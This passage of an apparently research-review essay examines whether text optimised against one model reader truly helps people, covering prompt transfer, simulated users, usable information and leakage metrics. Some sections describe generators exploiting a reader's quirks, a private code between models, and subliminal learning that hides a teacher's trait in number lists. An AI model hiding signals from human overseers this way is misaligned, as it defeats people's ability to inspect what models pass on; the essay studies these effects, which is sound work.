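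The comparison is not entirely fair, because the models had instructions and the people had none. The models also supplied their top choices, whereas the researchers had to take a random sample of each person's highlights. Sampling GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 5's choices in the same way halved the gap between models and people, but didn't close it. So if a generator learns to include whatever one model selects as important, the result will probably be useful to a second model too, but this is weaker evidence about what a person would want.

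### Gibberish that works on several models

A gain can also carry over to B when the text contains almost no information. Deng and colleagues tested RLPrompt's two-token prompts for classifying reviews as positive or negative on seven models from the RoBERTa and GPT-2 families. RoBERTa large classified 82.8% of the reviews correctly with a human-written prompt and 90.7% with prompts tuned on that model itself. With prompts tuned on three of the four GPT-2 models, it reached between 86.7% and 90.5%, so about half to nearly all of the gain carried over from a different model family.

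The same two tokens precede the answer to every review, so they can't contain information about any particular review. At most they give a hint about the task that a person wouldn't recognise. One prompt learned for a related task, rewriting a sentence to change its sentiment, was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When the researchers restricted the generator to fluent prompts, a score for preserving the sentence's meaning fell from 72.1 to 52.4.

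Gibberish doesn't always carry over this well. AutoPrompt's prompts lost most of their gain on other models, and RLPrompt's prompts from larger models often did much worse on smaller ones. The models also date from around 2019 and continue a text rather than follow instructions. But RLPrompt is still a clear counterexample to the argument that a gain must come from information if it carries over to a second model.

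Newer models can also use text that looks like nonsense. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, began with an ordinary sentence, shuffled its words and inserted exclamation marks. A search then replaced one token at a time, keeping the changes that made two small models most likely to translate the string back into the original sentence. A maths problem about a girl collecting starfish became a string that included "algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly."

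The researchers gave five other models the strings along with questions in plain English. Some questions were about invented facts, so the models couldn't answer from memory, and others were simple maths problems. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Version of the text | Invented facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 88 |
| Shuffled, with exclamation marks | 54 | 27 |
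| After the search | 80 | 54 |

Unlike RLPrompt's prompts, these strings contain the information needed to answer. Most of the names and numbers from the original are still there, and the method worked much less well when the researchers tried to keep the original words out. So the strings are better evidence against the last premise, that information which helps models also helps people. The text became far more useful to models the search had never used, presumably without becoming any easier for people. Duan and colleagues didn't test this on people, though, and a patient person might pick out enough names and numbers to answer some of the questions.

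### Limits that people have and models don't

Text that looks normal can still be useless to people. Suppose the notes on a long report define 20 abbreviations, then put every figure into a single 3,000-word paragraph. Two models might each answer nine out of ten questions correctly from these notes. A person reading 250 words a minute would take 12 minutes to read the paragraph. By the end they would have forgotten many of the abbreviations, and they might well have stopped paying attention halfway through.

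These notes contain real information and don't exploit any odd reaction to particular words. Testing them on a third or fourth model wouldn't reveal the problem, even if the models' training had nothing in common, because a model can refer back to any part of the page for each answer. The last premise therefore fails whichever second model is used, unless the test somehow imposes human limits on it.

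Some evidence suggests that models and people find different things difficult. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to estimate the difficulty of real exam questions, then compared the estimates with students' results. The average rank correlation was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for medical licensing questions to 0.41 for maths questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. The models' estimates matched one another better than the students' results.

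The researchers also measured difficulty by whether the models themselves answered each question correctly. This measure, which is closer to a downstream-success reward, matched the students' results even less closely than the estimates did, because the models correctly answered many questions that were hard for students.

Models and people also differ in how they do on word puzzles. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test based on Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had missed. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found a correlation of 0.46 between different models' results on word puzzles, and correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between model results and human difficulty. The paper warns against reading much into that gap because one measure uses whole puzzles and the other uses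 single words.

This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies gave people and models a text meant to help them. But a generator rewarded for a model's success learns to explain whatever is hard for that model, and may leave out explanations that only people need.

### What a pass and a failure are worth

A test with a second model can still be worth running. How much the result should change a developer's mind depends on what the developer believed beforehand and on how often text that helps people would pass, compared with text that doesn't.

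Take 1,000 optimised texts, each of which raised its tuning reader's score. Suppose that 400 of them would help people, 300 exploit a quirk that models share and 300 exploit a quirk of one reader. Suppose also that the useful texts have a 0.9 chance of passing with a second model, the shared quirks 0.8 and the single-reader quirks 0.1. These numbers are invented, but they make the logic easy to follow:

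| Source of the gain | Texts | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would help people | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Quirk that models share | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Quirk of one reader | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| Total | 1,000 | 630 | 370 |

Of the 630 texts that pass, 360 (57%) would help people, compared with 40 (11%) of the 370 that fail. The developer's initial estimate was 40%, so a pass raises it by 17 percentage points and a failure lowers it by 29. A pass doubles the odds that a text helps people, and a failure divides them by 5.5.

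A pass is weaker evidence that a text is useful because shared quirks pass almost as often as useful texts do. The test removes nearly all the single-reader quirks but leaves 240 of the 300 shared ones. Even if the second model caught every single-reader quirk, the share of passing texts that are useful would rise only from 57% to 60%. Also requiring a pass with a third model of the same sort would raise it from 57% to 62%, assuming the second and third models' results are independent for each kind of text, which they probably aren't.

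A failure is worth more because useful texts rarely fail in this example. If 40% of them failed, perhaps because the second model lacked some necessary knowledge, a failure would be much weaker evidence. This matters when a developer looks for a second model that is less related to the tuning reader:

| Second model | Chance useful text passes | Chance shared quirk passes | Helps people, after a pass | Helps people, after a failure |
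|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.9 | 0.8 | 57% | 11% |
| Less related | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% | 8% |
| Less related and weaker | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% | 25% |

If the second model is less related to the first but reads just as well, a pass adds 35 points and a failure subtracts 32, so the two results are almost equally informative. If it is both less related and weaker, a pass becomes more informative than a failure.

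A second model can look independent of the first because it often makes unrelated errors. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models chose the better response only 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the leading models and 50% for guessing. A model that is wrong this often will also fail to benefit from some good texts.

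The result also depends on which kind of quirk the developer suspects. If only 100 of the 1,000 texts exploited a shared quirk and 500 exploited a quirk of one reader, a pass with the original second model would raise the figure from 40% to 73%. A pass is therefore more reassuring when the developer mainly worries that the generator has fitted one particular model than when the worry is that it writes for models in general. Leaked answers count as shared quirks here.

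### What models and people have in common

Someone could object that this makes models sound too different from people. Models learned to read from text that people wrote, mostly for other people, so text that helps two models should usually help a person as well.

There is something to this. The models in *The Shared Word* generally did better on puzzles that more of the human judgments had got right. Models released in 2026 agreed with people's highlights nearly three times as much as those released in 2024, according to Nakayashiki and Watanabe, and by their measure had almost reached the level at which two people agree with each other. (The newer models in the study were also more often large commercial ones, so their age may not be the reason.)

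But models resemble people less on hard cases. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared how models and people chose between pairs of social media posts in a content moderation task. On the fifth of pairs that each model reasoned about least, models made the same choice as the person 75% to 95% of the time. On the fifth they reasoned about most, they did so 51% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Optimisation can also take a text far from anything people would write, and having learned from human writing is then less of a guarantee that models and people will respond alike.

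Agreement between models tracked people's ratings in the survey by Pal and colleagues, but this adds very little evidence because the survey was small and measured only opinions.

The resemblance between models and people justifies more optimism before the test, but it doesn't make a pass stronger evidence. Suppose a developer starts with a 70% chance that the text helps people, instead of 40%, and divides the remaining 30% equally between the two kinds of quirk. With the original second model, a pass raises the 70% to 82% and a failure lowers it to 30%. Starting at 70% might be sensible for a page of plain English instructions that went through a handful of edits. Anyone who looked at one of RLPrompt's two-token prompts would start much lower, at perhaps 2%, and a pass would raise that to about 4%.

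## When the model reader is stronger or weaker than the audience

Even if the model reader has no quirks, it and a person could benefit from different texts because they need different amounts of help. The generator gets no reward for stating what the model reader can work out, even if the audience needs it stated. When the model reader can work out very little, the generator has to spell out everything, including things the audience already knows.

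One reader can be stronger than another in at least five ways: it can have more background knowledge, fill in missing steps better, hold more of the text in mind at once, read carefully for longer, or be better at noticing an error and carrying on correctly. A small language model may recognise more abbreviations than most people but still get a subtraction wrong that most adults could do.

These abilities don't always go together in models either. In the tests by Pal and colleagues, GPT-OSS was the best of the reader models at solving clinical problems on its own, but the weakest model's reasoning still misled it badly.

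### A simple model of missing steps

Suppose that every text leaves gaps between what it states and what the reader has to work out, and that each gap has a length in steps. Call the longest gap a reader can fill its reach. A reader then succeeds with a text if

largest gap ≤ reach

Say one of the ten questions about the report asks by what percentage profit per employee rose from 2023 to 2024. The notes say that profit per employee was £20,000 in 2023, and that in 2024 the company had revenue of £50 million, costs of £38 million and 500 employees. A reader has to subtract the costs from the revenue (£12 million), divide by the number of employees (£24,000), subtract the 2023 figure (£4,000) and divide by that figure (20%). This is a gap of four steps. Here is how three readers would do with these notes and two other versions:

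| What the notes add to the 2023 figure | Steps left | Reach of 5 | Reach of 2 | Reach of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, costs and employees in 2024 | 4 | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Profit per employee in 2024 | 2 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| The answer, 20% | 0 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

If the tuning reader has a reach of five, all three versions earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour one that an audience with a reach of two could use. A length limit can make this worse. If other questions depend on revenue, costs and number of employees, the notes have to include those anyway, and also stating profit per employee would use up tokens that could help with another question.

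Real readers make occasional mistakes at each step rather than having a fixed reach. If a reader gets each step right 99% of the time, shortening the gap from four steps to two raises its chance of success only from 96% to 98%. If a reader gets each step right 70% of the time, the chance rises from 24% to 49%. The more helpful notes still get a higher reward with the strong reader, but the difference is so small that chance variation in its answers could hide it.

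If the tuning reader has a reach of zero, the generator has to either write out all four calculations or just state the answer. Stating the answer takes far fewer words, so a length limit will favour it whenever the generator can predict the question. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains a tutor on how much a student improves, deals with this by disqualifying any conversation in which the tutor gives the solution. The rule also covers help that makes the remaining work trivial, since a tutor could otherwise stop just short of the answer.

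The simple model, in which a text that works for one reader works for every reader with a longer reach, would make a weak tuning reader the safe choice, but it leaves out the drawbacks of reading explanations one doesn't need. *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) describes an "expertise reversal effect" in human teaching, in which guidance that helps beginners is unnecessary for advanced learners and can hold them back. In one experiment on coordinate geometry, people who knew little learned more from worked examples than from practice, while people who knew more showed no significant difference between the two.

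### Explanations tuned on a small student

Cetin and colleagues tested whether text tuned on a small model would help a larger one. They trained a teacher model with 7 billion parameters to write explanations, and a student model of the same size read them and supplied the reward. But they used about 17,000 of the finished explanations as training data for new students, which had to solve other problems with no explanation to read.

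A new student with 7 billion parameters improved from 39.2% to 49.5% on average over three benchmarks, and one with 32 billion improved from 53.2% to 73.2%. The explanations therefore raised the larger student's score by about twice as many points, even though the reward came from a small student. But a larger student may learn more from any good material, since edited reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek R1 raised the same two students' scores by 7.4 and 18.2 points. All the students came from the Qwen family, so the experiment provides little evidence about other kinds of reader.

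The reward's penalty for steps that the student wouldn't expect comes close to measuring the largest gap, because it depends on the single worst token as well as the average. If it used only the average, the teacher could hide one big leap in a lot of easy text. The researchers also found that the teacher could produce repetitive and overly long explanations when they balanced the parts of the reward poorly.

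How well a student could read an explanation also predicted how useful the explanation would be for training. Before training the teacher with the reward, the researchers had it write 16 explanations of each problem and ranked them by the reward. They then trained a separate student on the explanations at each rank, and the students' results correlated with the ranking at over 0.89. The correlation may not hold for students that differ more from the one that supplied the reward.

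### Small students and long reasoning

The best training text can depend on the student's size. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 maths problems. One set of solutions used short reasoning and the other used long reasoning with more reflection along the way. These are the Qwen students' average scores on five maths benchmarks, in percent:

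| Student's parameters | Trained on short reasoning | Trained on long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 |

Four Llama students showed the same pattern. A developer who compared the two sets on the largest Qwen student would choose the long reasoning, which is about 7 points worse for the student with 1.5 billion parameters.

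The simple model doesn't predict this, because in that model extra steps can only help a weak reader. But the long reasoning differed from the short reasoning in more than the number of steps. A different model wrote it, and it included second thoughts as well as progress towards the answer. Knowledge also mattered, since a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters had a much smaller disadvantage with long reasoning than a general model of the same size.

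Weak models seem to handle long reasoning better when they only have to read it than when they are trained on it. In the test by Roytburg and colleagues, the wordier of the 12 author models tended to help weak readers more. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens and was the second most useful author, while Gemma 3 12B averaged 686 and ranked seventh. Perhaps a reader can use a step it could never have produced, whereas a student trained on such steps has to produce them itself. The two experiments used different models and problems, though, so this is only a possible explanation.

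Results from the same 12 author models give some evidence that strong models leave gaps in their reasoning. Training rewards reasoning models mainly for correct final answers, so their reasoning only has to be good enough for the model that wrote it. The more accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weak readers (a correlation of −0.39), and controlling for length hardly changed this. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but came 11th for usefulness. However, Kimi K2 Thinking had the third-highest accuracy and was the most useful, so a strong model's reasoning can still suit weak readers.

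A modest difference in the readers' strength didn't matter much in this experiment. OLMo 3 7B is somewhat stronger than the two weak readers but ranked the authors in much the same order, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.96.

Gibberish prompts that RLPrompt and AutoPrompt tuned on larger models also tended to transfer worse. Those prompts contain no reasoning to skip, so missing steps can't be the only reason text tuned on a strong model fails with a weaker one.

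### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In one chess experiment, a weaker model helped choose teaching material for people. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal calculations for concepts that might explain why it preferred one plan to another, then collected positions that illustrated each concept.

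They tested which concepts were teachable by using an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose the latest version that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the moves, so the student could play chess but hadn't yet learned the concept. They trained it on some of the positions, tested it on others, and compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. Another filter removed concepts that already seemed to be present in human games.

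Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on some of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new ones on the same concepts. In total, they found AlphaZero's move in about 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points, after seeing only four examples of each concept.

The result shows that people can learn at least some concepts that passed the filter, but not that the filter helped. Nobody taught the grandmasters any of the rejected concepts or gave them random AlphaZero positions to study. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. For one concept, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but not in another puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues warn that teaching a program may be inherently different from teaching a person.

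### Strong models that pretend to be weak

A developer who has only a strong model could tell it to act like a beginner, but a model can't easily set aside what it knows. In a study of exam difficulty, Li and colleagues told models to perform at the level of weaker students, and the models couldn't suppress their knowledge enough to do it. The study relied on instructions alone and didn't give the models examples of real students' mistakes or train them on students' answers.

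*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) had more success by simulating students at several ability levels, and it checked the results against a US national maths assessment. When real students found one question easy and another hard, the simulations correctly identified the harder one about 77% to 90% of the time. Models that were worse at maths were often better at imitating struggling students.

Training on records of real people can make a simulation more accurate. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on many students' answers, then adapted copies of it to individual students. In chess, these copies predicted a player's move 51% of the time. GPT-5.4, given a description of the player and told to imitate them, predicted it 23% of the time. The difference was much smaller for multiple-choice maths answers, at 64% against 61%.

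The researchers then trained chess tutors with simulated students. A tutor earned its reward when the student replaced a bad move with a better one after reading the tutor's advice. Eight competitive players rated the results:

| Tutor | Advice without a misleading error (%) | Teaching quality (1 to 5) | Personalisation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.7 | 2.99 | 2.80 |
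| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6 | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5 | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim reward also penalised advice that misdescribed the board and scored how well the advice followed the intended teaching style. These additions could explain most of the improvement in accuracy and personalisation. They targeted teaching quality less directly, and StudentSim's lead over GPT-5.4 on that measure was only 0.23 points. The players only judged the advice, so the study doesn't show that anyone's chess improved.

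The simulated students may also have been too easy to teach. The researchers trained them to give the correct answer after guidance, whether or not a real student would have found it. In one position, the tutor hinted at a queen move without naming the square, and the simulated student found the move. The real player had missed it and never saw the hint. If simulated students can work out what a hint omits more easily than real ones can, a tutor trained on them will explain too little.

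### Whether people benefit from training with simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared two simulated users. One was an ordinary model, and the other was a copy of it trained on messages people sent to chatbots. They trained one assistant with each, using judge models' ratings of the conversations as the reward, and then gave the assistants to people for writing tasks.

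In conversations with the role-playing user, training raised the assistant's rating from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But in the study with 283 people, participants preferred this assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user to the untrained one 58% of the time. These preferences don't measure whether either assistant helped people write better.

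On a benchmark built from real requests, using a larger model as the role-player didn't significantly improve the assistants trained with it. Assistants trained with three sizes of the best role-player beat the untrained assistant 60% to 63% of the time. When the simulated user was instead trained on people's messages, increasing its size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 68% to 75%. Extra capability seems to help a simulated user when it is also trained on human behaviour.

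Role-playing models can also be too patient and helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found that the simulated users were too cooperative, which made agents look more successful than they were with people. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that people planning a trip or a meal tended to work step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once.

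Even so, a simulated user may be good enough for comparing finished assistants. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulated users given profiles of people's backgrounds and message styles produced ratings that correlated with human ratings at about 0.7, for both maths tutoring and document writing. But training an assistant to get high ratings from a simulated user requires a more accurate simulation, because the assistant will learn to exploit the differences between the simulated user and people.

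### Matching the reader to the audience

Frontier models now outperform most people on many tasks, so the best available model will often be a stronger reader than the audience. The obvious remedy is to use a weaker model, perhaps one that matches the audience's score on some test questions.

Two readers can get the same score for different reasons. Suppose a small model and a person each use the notes to answer ten questions, and both get six right. The model misses four that need arithmetic, while the person misses four whose answers come near the end of a long paragraph, because they have stopped concentrating. Adding worked calculations would help the model but make the paragraph even longer for the person.

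Research on reading speed shows another problem with using a weaker model. People tend to slow down at unexpected words, so a language model's estimate of how unexpected each word is can help predict how long people will take to read it. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most of the models tested made the best predictions after training on about two billion tokens, and that their predictions got worse with further training. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) describes the same decline as models get better at predicting the next word. But two billion tokens is very little training by current standards, and a model with so little would probably be hopeless at answering questions about a report, which most people can do.

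A better choice is a reader that lacks only what the audience lacks. The student version of AlphaZero lacked one concept but could still play chess. For notes that explain a medical report to patients, the reader shouldn't know the medical terms, but it needn't be bad at arithmetic. A developer could imitate limited patience by showing the reader only the first 300 words, which would reward the generator for putting the most important facts there.

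If an exact match isn't possible, a reader slightly weaker than the audience is the better choice under the simple model, as long as the developer limits length and forbids the generator from stating the answers. The reader still has to be able to do the task. In the prover-verifier experiments, training became unstable with the smallest verifier.

A reader trained on records of people is a closer match, but only to how those people responded to the texts they saw. The more realistic simulated user in the experiment by Suh and colleagues learned from conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. As training changes a generator, it may write text unlike any in those records, and the simulated reader's responses will then become less reliable. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulated user as the assistant changes and collecting conversations from a wider range of tasks,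 which would both require more data from people.

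## Telling useful information from one reader's quirks

Suppose some notes greatly help the model they were optimised for, slightly help another model and don't help people at all. How useful a text is depends on what its reader can do with it, so there is no reader-independent measure of usefulness that could show a developer whether the notes contain useful information or exploit a quirk of the first model.

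### Information that a reader can use

Classical information theory has a measure that doesn't depend on the reader: how much a text would reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, show the problem with this measure using the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Unlimited computing power could break the encryption, so by the classical measure the messages contain as much information about the opponent's plans as the decrypted text does, even though someone without the key learns nothing from them.

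Xu and colleagues propose a measure called V-information, where V is a set of readers chosen in advance:

V-information = lowest average surprise without the text − lowest average surprise with the text

A reader's surprise is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer, and "lowest" refers to the surprise of the best reader in V. On a four-option question, a reader that can't tell which option is right gives each a probability of 1/4, so its surprise is 2 bits. If the notes let the best reader in V give the right answer a probability of 1/2 every time, the surprise falls to 1 bit, so the notes contain 1 bit of usable information about the answer. Encrypted notes would leave the surprise at 2 bits and so contain no usable information, unless V includes a reader with the key. In that case, they contain as much as the originals.

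Processing a text cannot add information by the classical measure, but it can add usable information. Decryption is the most obvious example. Stating the difference between two years' sales also adds usable information for readers who are bad at subtraction, even though the two figures already implied it.

V-information measures how much a text helps the readers in V when they make the best use of it. It is never negative, because those readers can always ignore a text that would mislead them. Researchers also usually let the models in V learn from examples how to use the text. A frozen reader can't learn, and some of the notes and plans described earlier made their readers do worse. The gain measured with a frozen reader may therefore be quite different from the V-information.

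Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, estimated how much usable information product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, contained for models and people. GPT-5-mini selected or rejected each product, and the researchers trained smaller models to predict its decisions with and without the listing text. Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contained 0.645 bits of information about GPT-5-mini's decision, out of a possible 1, and later listings contained 0.143 bits more. People estimated how well someone else could predict their own choices from the listing. For them, the change was −0.015 bits, with a confidence interval that included zero.

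So the changes to the listings seem to affect a model but hardly affect people, although the human figure depends on people's own estimates. The study can't show that sellers made the changes deliberately or that ChatGPT caused them. Information that helps predict a model's choice also doesn't necessarily help in choosing well, because a word such as "junk" can make the choice more predictable whether or not the product is any good.

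### Shorthand, languages and private codes

"Task-relevant information" therefore has to mean information that a stated audience can use for a stated task. Notes full of cardiologists' abbreviations may not help a small model that never learned them, but they inform cardiologists without exploiting any quirk of theirs.

Notes in Finnish help only readers who know Finnish. A quirk is something a model reader has that the intended audience lacks, so the model's ability to read Finnish is a quirk when the notes are for people who read only English, but not when they are for Finns.

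A private code between two models is harder to classify. Suppose a generator learns to write "amber kite" whenever the answer is B, because the tuning reader tends to choose B after those words. For that reader, the words contain usable information about the answer. If no one else will ever use the notes, the code works as well as Finnish would. But someone could translate the Finnish and check it against the report, while perhaps nobody knows that "amber kite" means anything. A developer might reject the code for that reason alone.

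A gain that only one reader gets can therefore come from real information. It is an exploit only if the text changes the reader's answers without giving it any relevant information. One clue is whether the text depends on the answer. Xu and colleagues prove that a text has zero V-information about an answer if the two are statistically independent. The gibberish prompts for classifying reviews were the same for every review, so they had zero V-information about the answers. They helped because the frozen model wasn't making the best use of the review itself.

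However, the same is true of good general advice. The plain English instructions that told GPT-4.1 Mini to work out what its first search had missed were also identical for every question. They contained no information about any particular answer, but they described a method that people could use too. So a text that never varies might exploit one reader's quirks or teach a useful method, and measuring its V-information about the answers can't show which.

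### A preference hidden in numbers

Models can also pass on something like a private code without anyone training them to communicate. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

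A person reading those numbers couldn't tell that the teacher liked cats. In the original experiments, students mostly didn't pick up the preference either unless they were the same model as the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests why. A trait shifts the teacher's internal calculations in a direction partly specific to that model, which affects even its choice of numbers. A student learns to imitate the numbers by shifting in the same direction, and this works less reliably in a model with different internals.

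The signal isn't completely confined to models related to the teacher. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose training histories they knew. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every control student. The control students had learned from numbers written by a teacher with no special preference. Chance alone would rarely produce this result in more than about 4% of runs.

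| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median rise among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14 | 2.5 |

The preference transferred to unrelated models, but much more weakly. In these small models, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

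Tang and colleagues then replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher used each number at the start of a list. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. A statistician could find the unusual frequencies but couldn't tell that they meant "cat".

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a standard opening instruction identifying the student as Qwen. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test included the same instruction and in 13% when it didn't, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues did get it with full training. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning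 in Open-Weight Models* (2026), one model, Ministral, showed essentially no effect.

Ordinary language may carry traits between unrelated models better than numbers do, according to work described in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). But prose can also hint at a trait in ways any reader might pick up, so it is a less clear example of a signal that only one model picks up.

In all these experiments, the student trained on the teacher's output, often on thousands of examples. A frozen model that reads a page of notes isn't trained on them. Subliminal learning is therefore a reason for caution when a developer trains a model on generated explanations, as Cetin and colleagues did, but it isn't evidence that a generator could hide a similar signal in notes for a frozen model.

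### Splitting a gain into text and reader

When several readers use the same texts, researchers can measure how much of a gain is specific to one of them without first deciding whether it is a quirk. Each gain is the sum of four parts:

gain = overall mean + text effect + reader effect + interaction

The text effect is how far a text's average gain lies above or below the overall mean, and the reader effect is the same for a reader. The interaction is whatever remains, which is the part due to this particular text with this particular reader. Here are invented gains, in points, for two texts with three models and a group of people:

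| | A | B | C | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 20 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Text 2 | 30 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 11.5 |
| Average | 25 | 15 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 14.5 |

A developer who tests only on A will choose text 2, which doesn't help people. The overall mean gain is 14.5 points. Text 2 averages 3 points below that and A averages 10.5 above it, so without any interaction A would gain 14.5 − 3 + 10.5 = 22 points from text 2. It gains 30, so the interaction is +8. People average 7 points below the overall mean, so they would gain 14.5 − 3 − 7 = 4.5 points from text 2 without any interaction. They gain nothing, so their interaction is −4.5.

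With only two texts, the interactions for text 1 are the same as for text 2 with the signs reversed (−8 for A and +4.5 for people). The table shows that A does unusually well with text 2 compared with text 1, but it would take more texts to tell which of the two is unusual.

The interactions also include chance variation. If each gain in this table has a standard error of 5 points, each interaction has one of about 3. A's +8 would then be unlikely to be due to chance, but people's −4.5 easily could be. Measuring each gain more than once, with new questions each time, would help separate real interactions from chance variation.

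The text effect depends on which readers are in the table, so it is not the reader-independent usefulness that the developer wanted. Suppose B and C are replaced by two near-copies of A, with the same gains as A. Text 2 now averages 22.5 points and text 1 averages 18.75, so text 2 looks better, although people still gain nothing from it. A's interaction with text 2 shrinks from 8 points to about 3, because most of A's quirk now counts as part of the text effect. If the notes are for people, the people's column matters more than any average.

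A large interaction between text and reader doesn't prove that the text exploits a quirk of that reader. Cardiologists would show a large interaction with notes written in their own shorthand, and so would a reader that already knows the answers.

Real readers differ in all these ways. Cheng and colleagues made four models answer directly from growing portions of the same reasoning. On competition maths, the four were about equally accurate at every length, even though they varied widely when they solved the problems themselves, so success depended almost entirely on the text. On multiple-choice questions that require specialist knowledge, the models' accuracy already differed before they saw any reasoning, and their ranking stayed much the same until near the end. On logic puzzles, all four started out poor and then diverged as the reasoning became informative, apparently because some could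 use the same text better than others.

### When the text gives the answer away

The four readers agreed on the maths problems mostly because they copied the answer once the reasoning stated it. An artifact that states the answer can help every reader about equally, which means a high average benefit and hardly any interaction between artifact and reader. It also has as much V-information about the answer as any text could, even though it may teach its readers nothing.

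Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for this. In their experiments, a writer answers a question and explains its answer, and a reader model has to predict what the writer answered. The reader tries with the question alone, with the explanation alone, and with both. If it succeeds with the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers calculate the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then take the plain average of the two:

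LAS = ½ × (gain from leaking explanations + gain from non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and they raise the reader's accuracy from 70% to 100%. The other 10 lower it from 70% to 60%. The average gain over all 100 is 26 points, but the leakage-adjusted score weights the two groups equally, so it is (30 − 10) ÷ 2 = 10 points.

This adjustment can reverse a ranking. On everyday multiple-choice questions, the reader predicted 92.3% of the answers with one model's explanations and 90.1% with people's explanations of their own answers. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 and people's scored 14.7. Hase and colleagues don't regard leaking as a fault in itself, since about 85% of the human explanations leaked too.

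Three of the researchers also did the reader's task on 600 examples. Their judgements of which explanations leaked the answer correlated with the model's at 0.53, but their gains from individual explanations correlated with the model's gains at only 0.29. People were better at predicting people's answers and models were better at predicting models' answers, by 12.8 points on average, so how well a reader did depended on who the writer was. Asking people to rate the explanations wouldn't have solved the problem, because the best predictor of a high rating from crowd workers was whether the explanation gave the answer away.

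The researchers then used the idea in training. Their objective rewarded explanations that helped the reader when it also had the question, and penalised those from which it could predict the answer without the question:

α × log p(answer | question and explanation) − (1 − α) × log p(answer | explanation)

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1. With the more stable of two training methods, leaks fell from 86% to 75% for one model, but only one of four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant.

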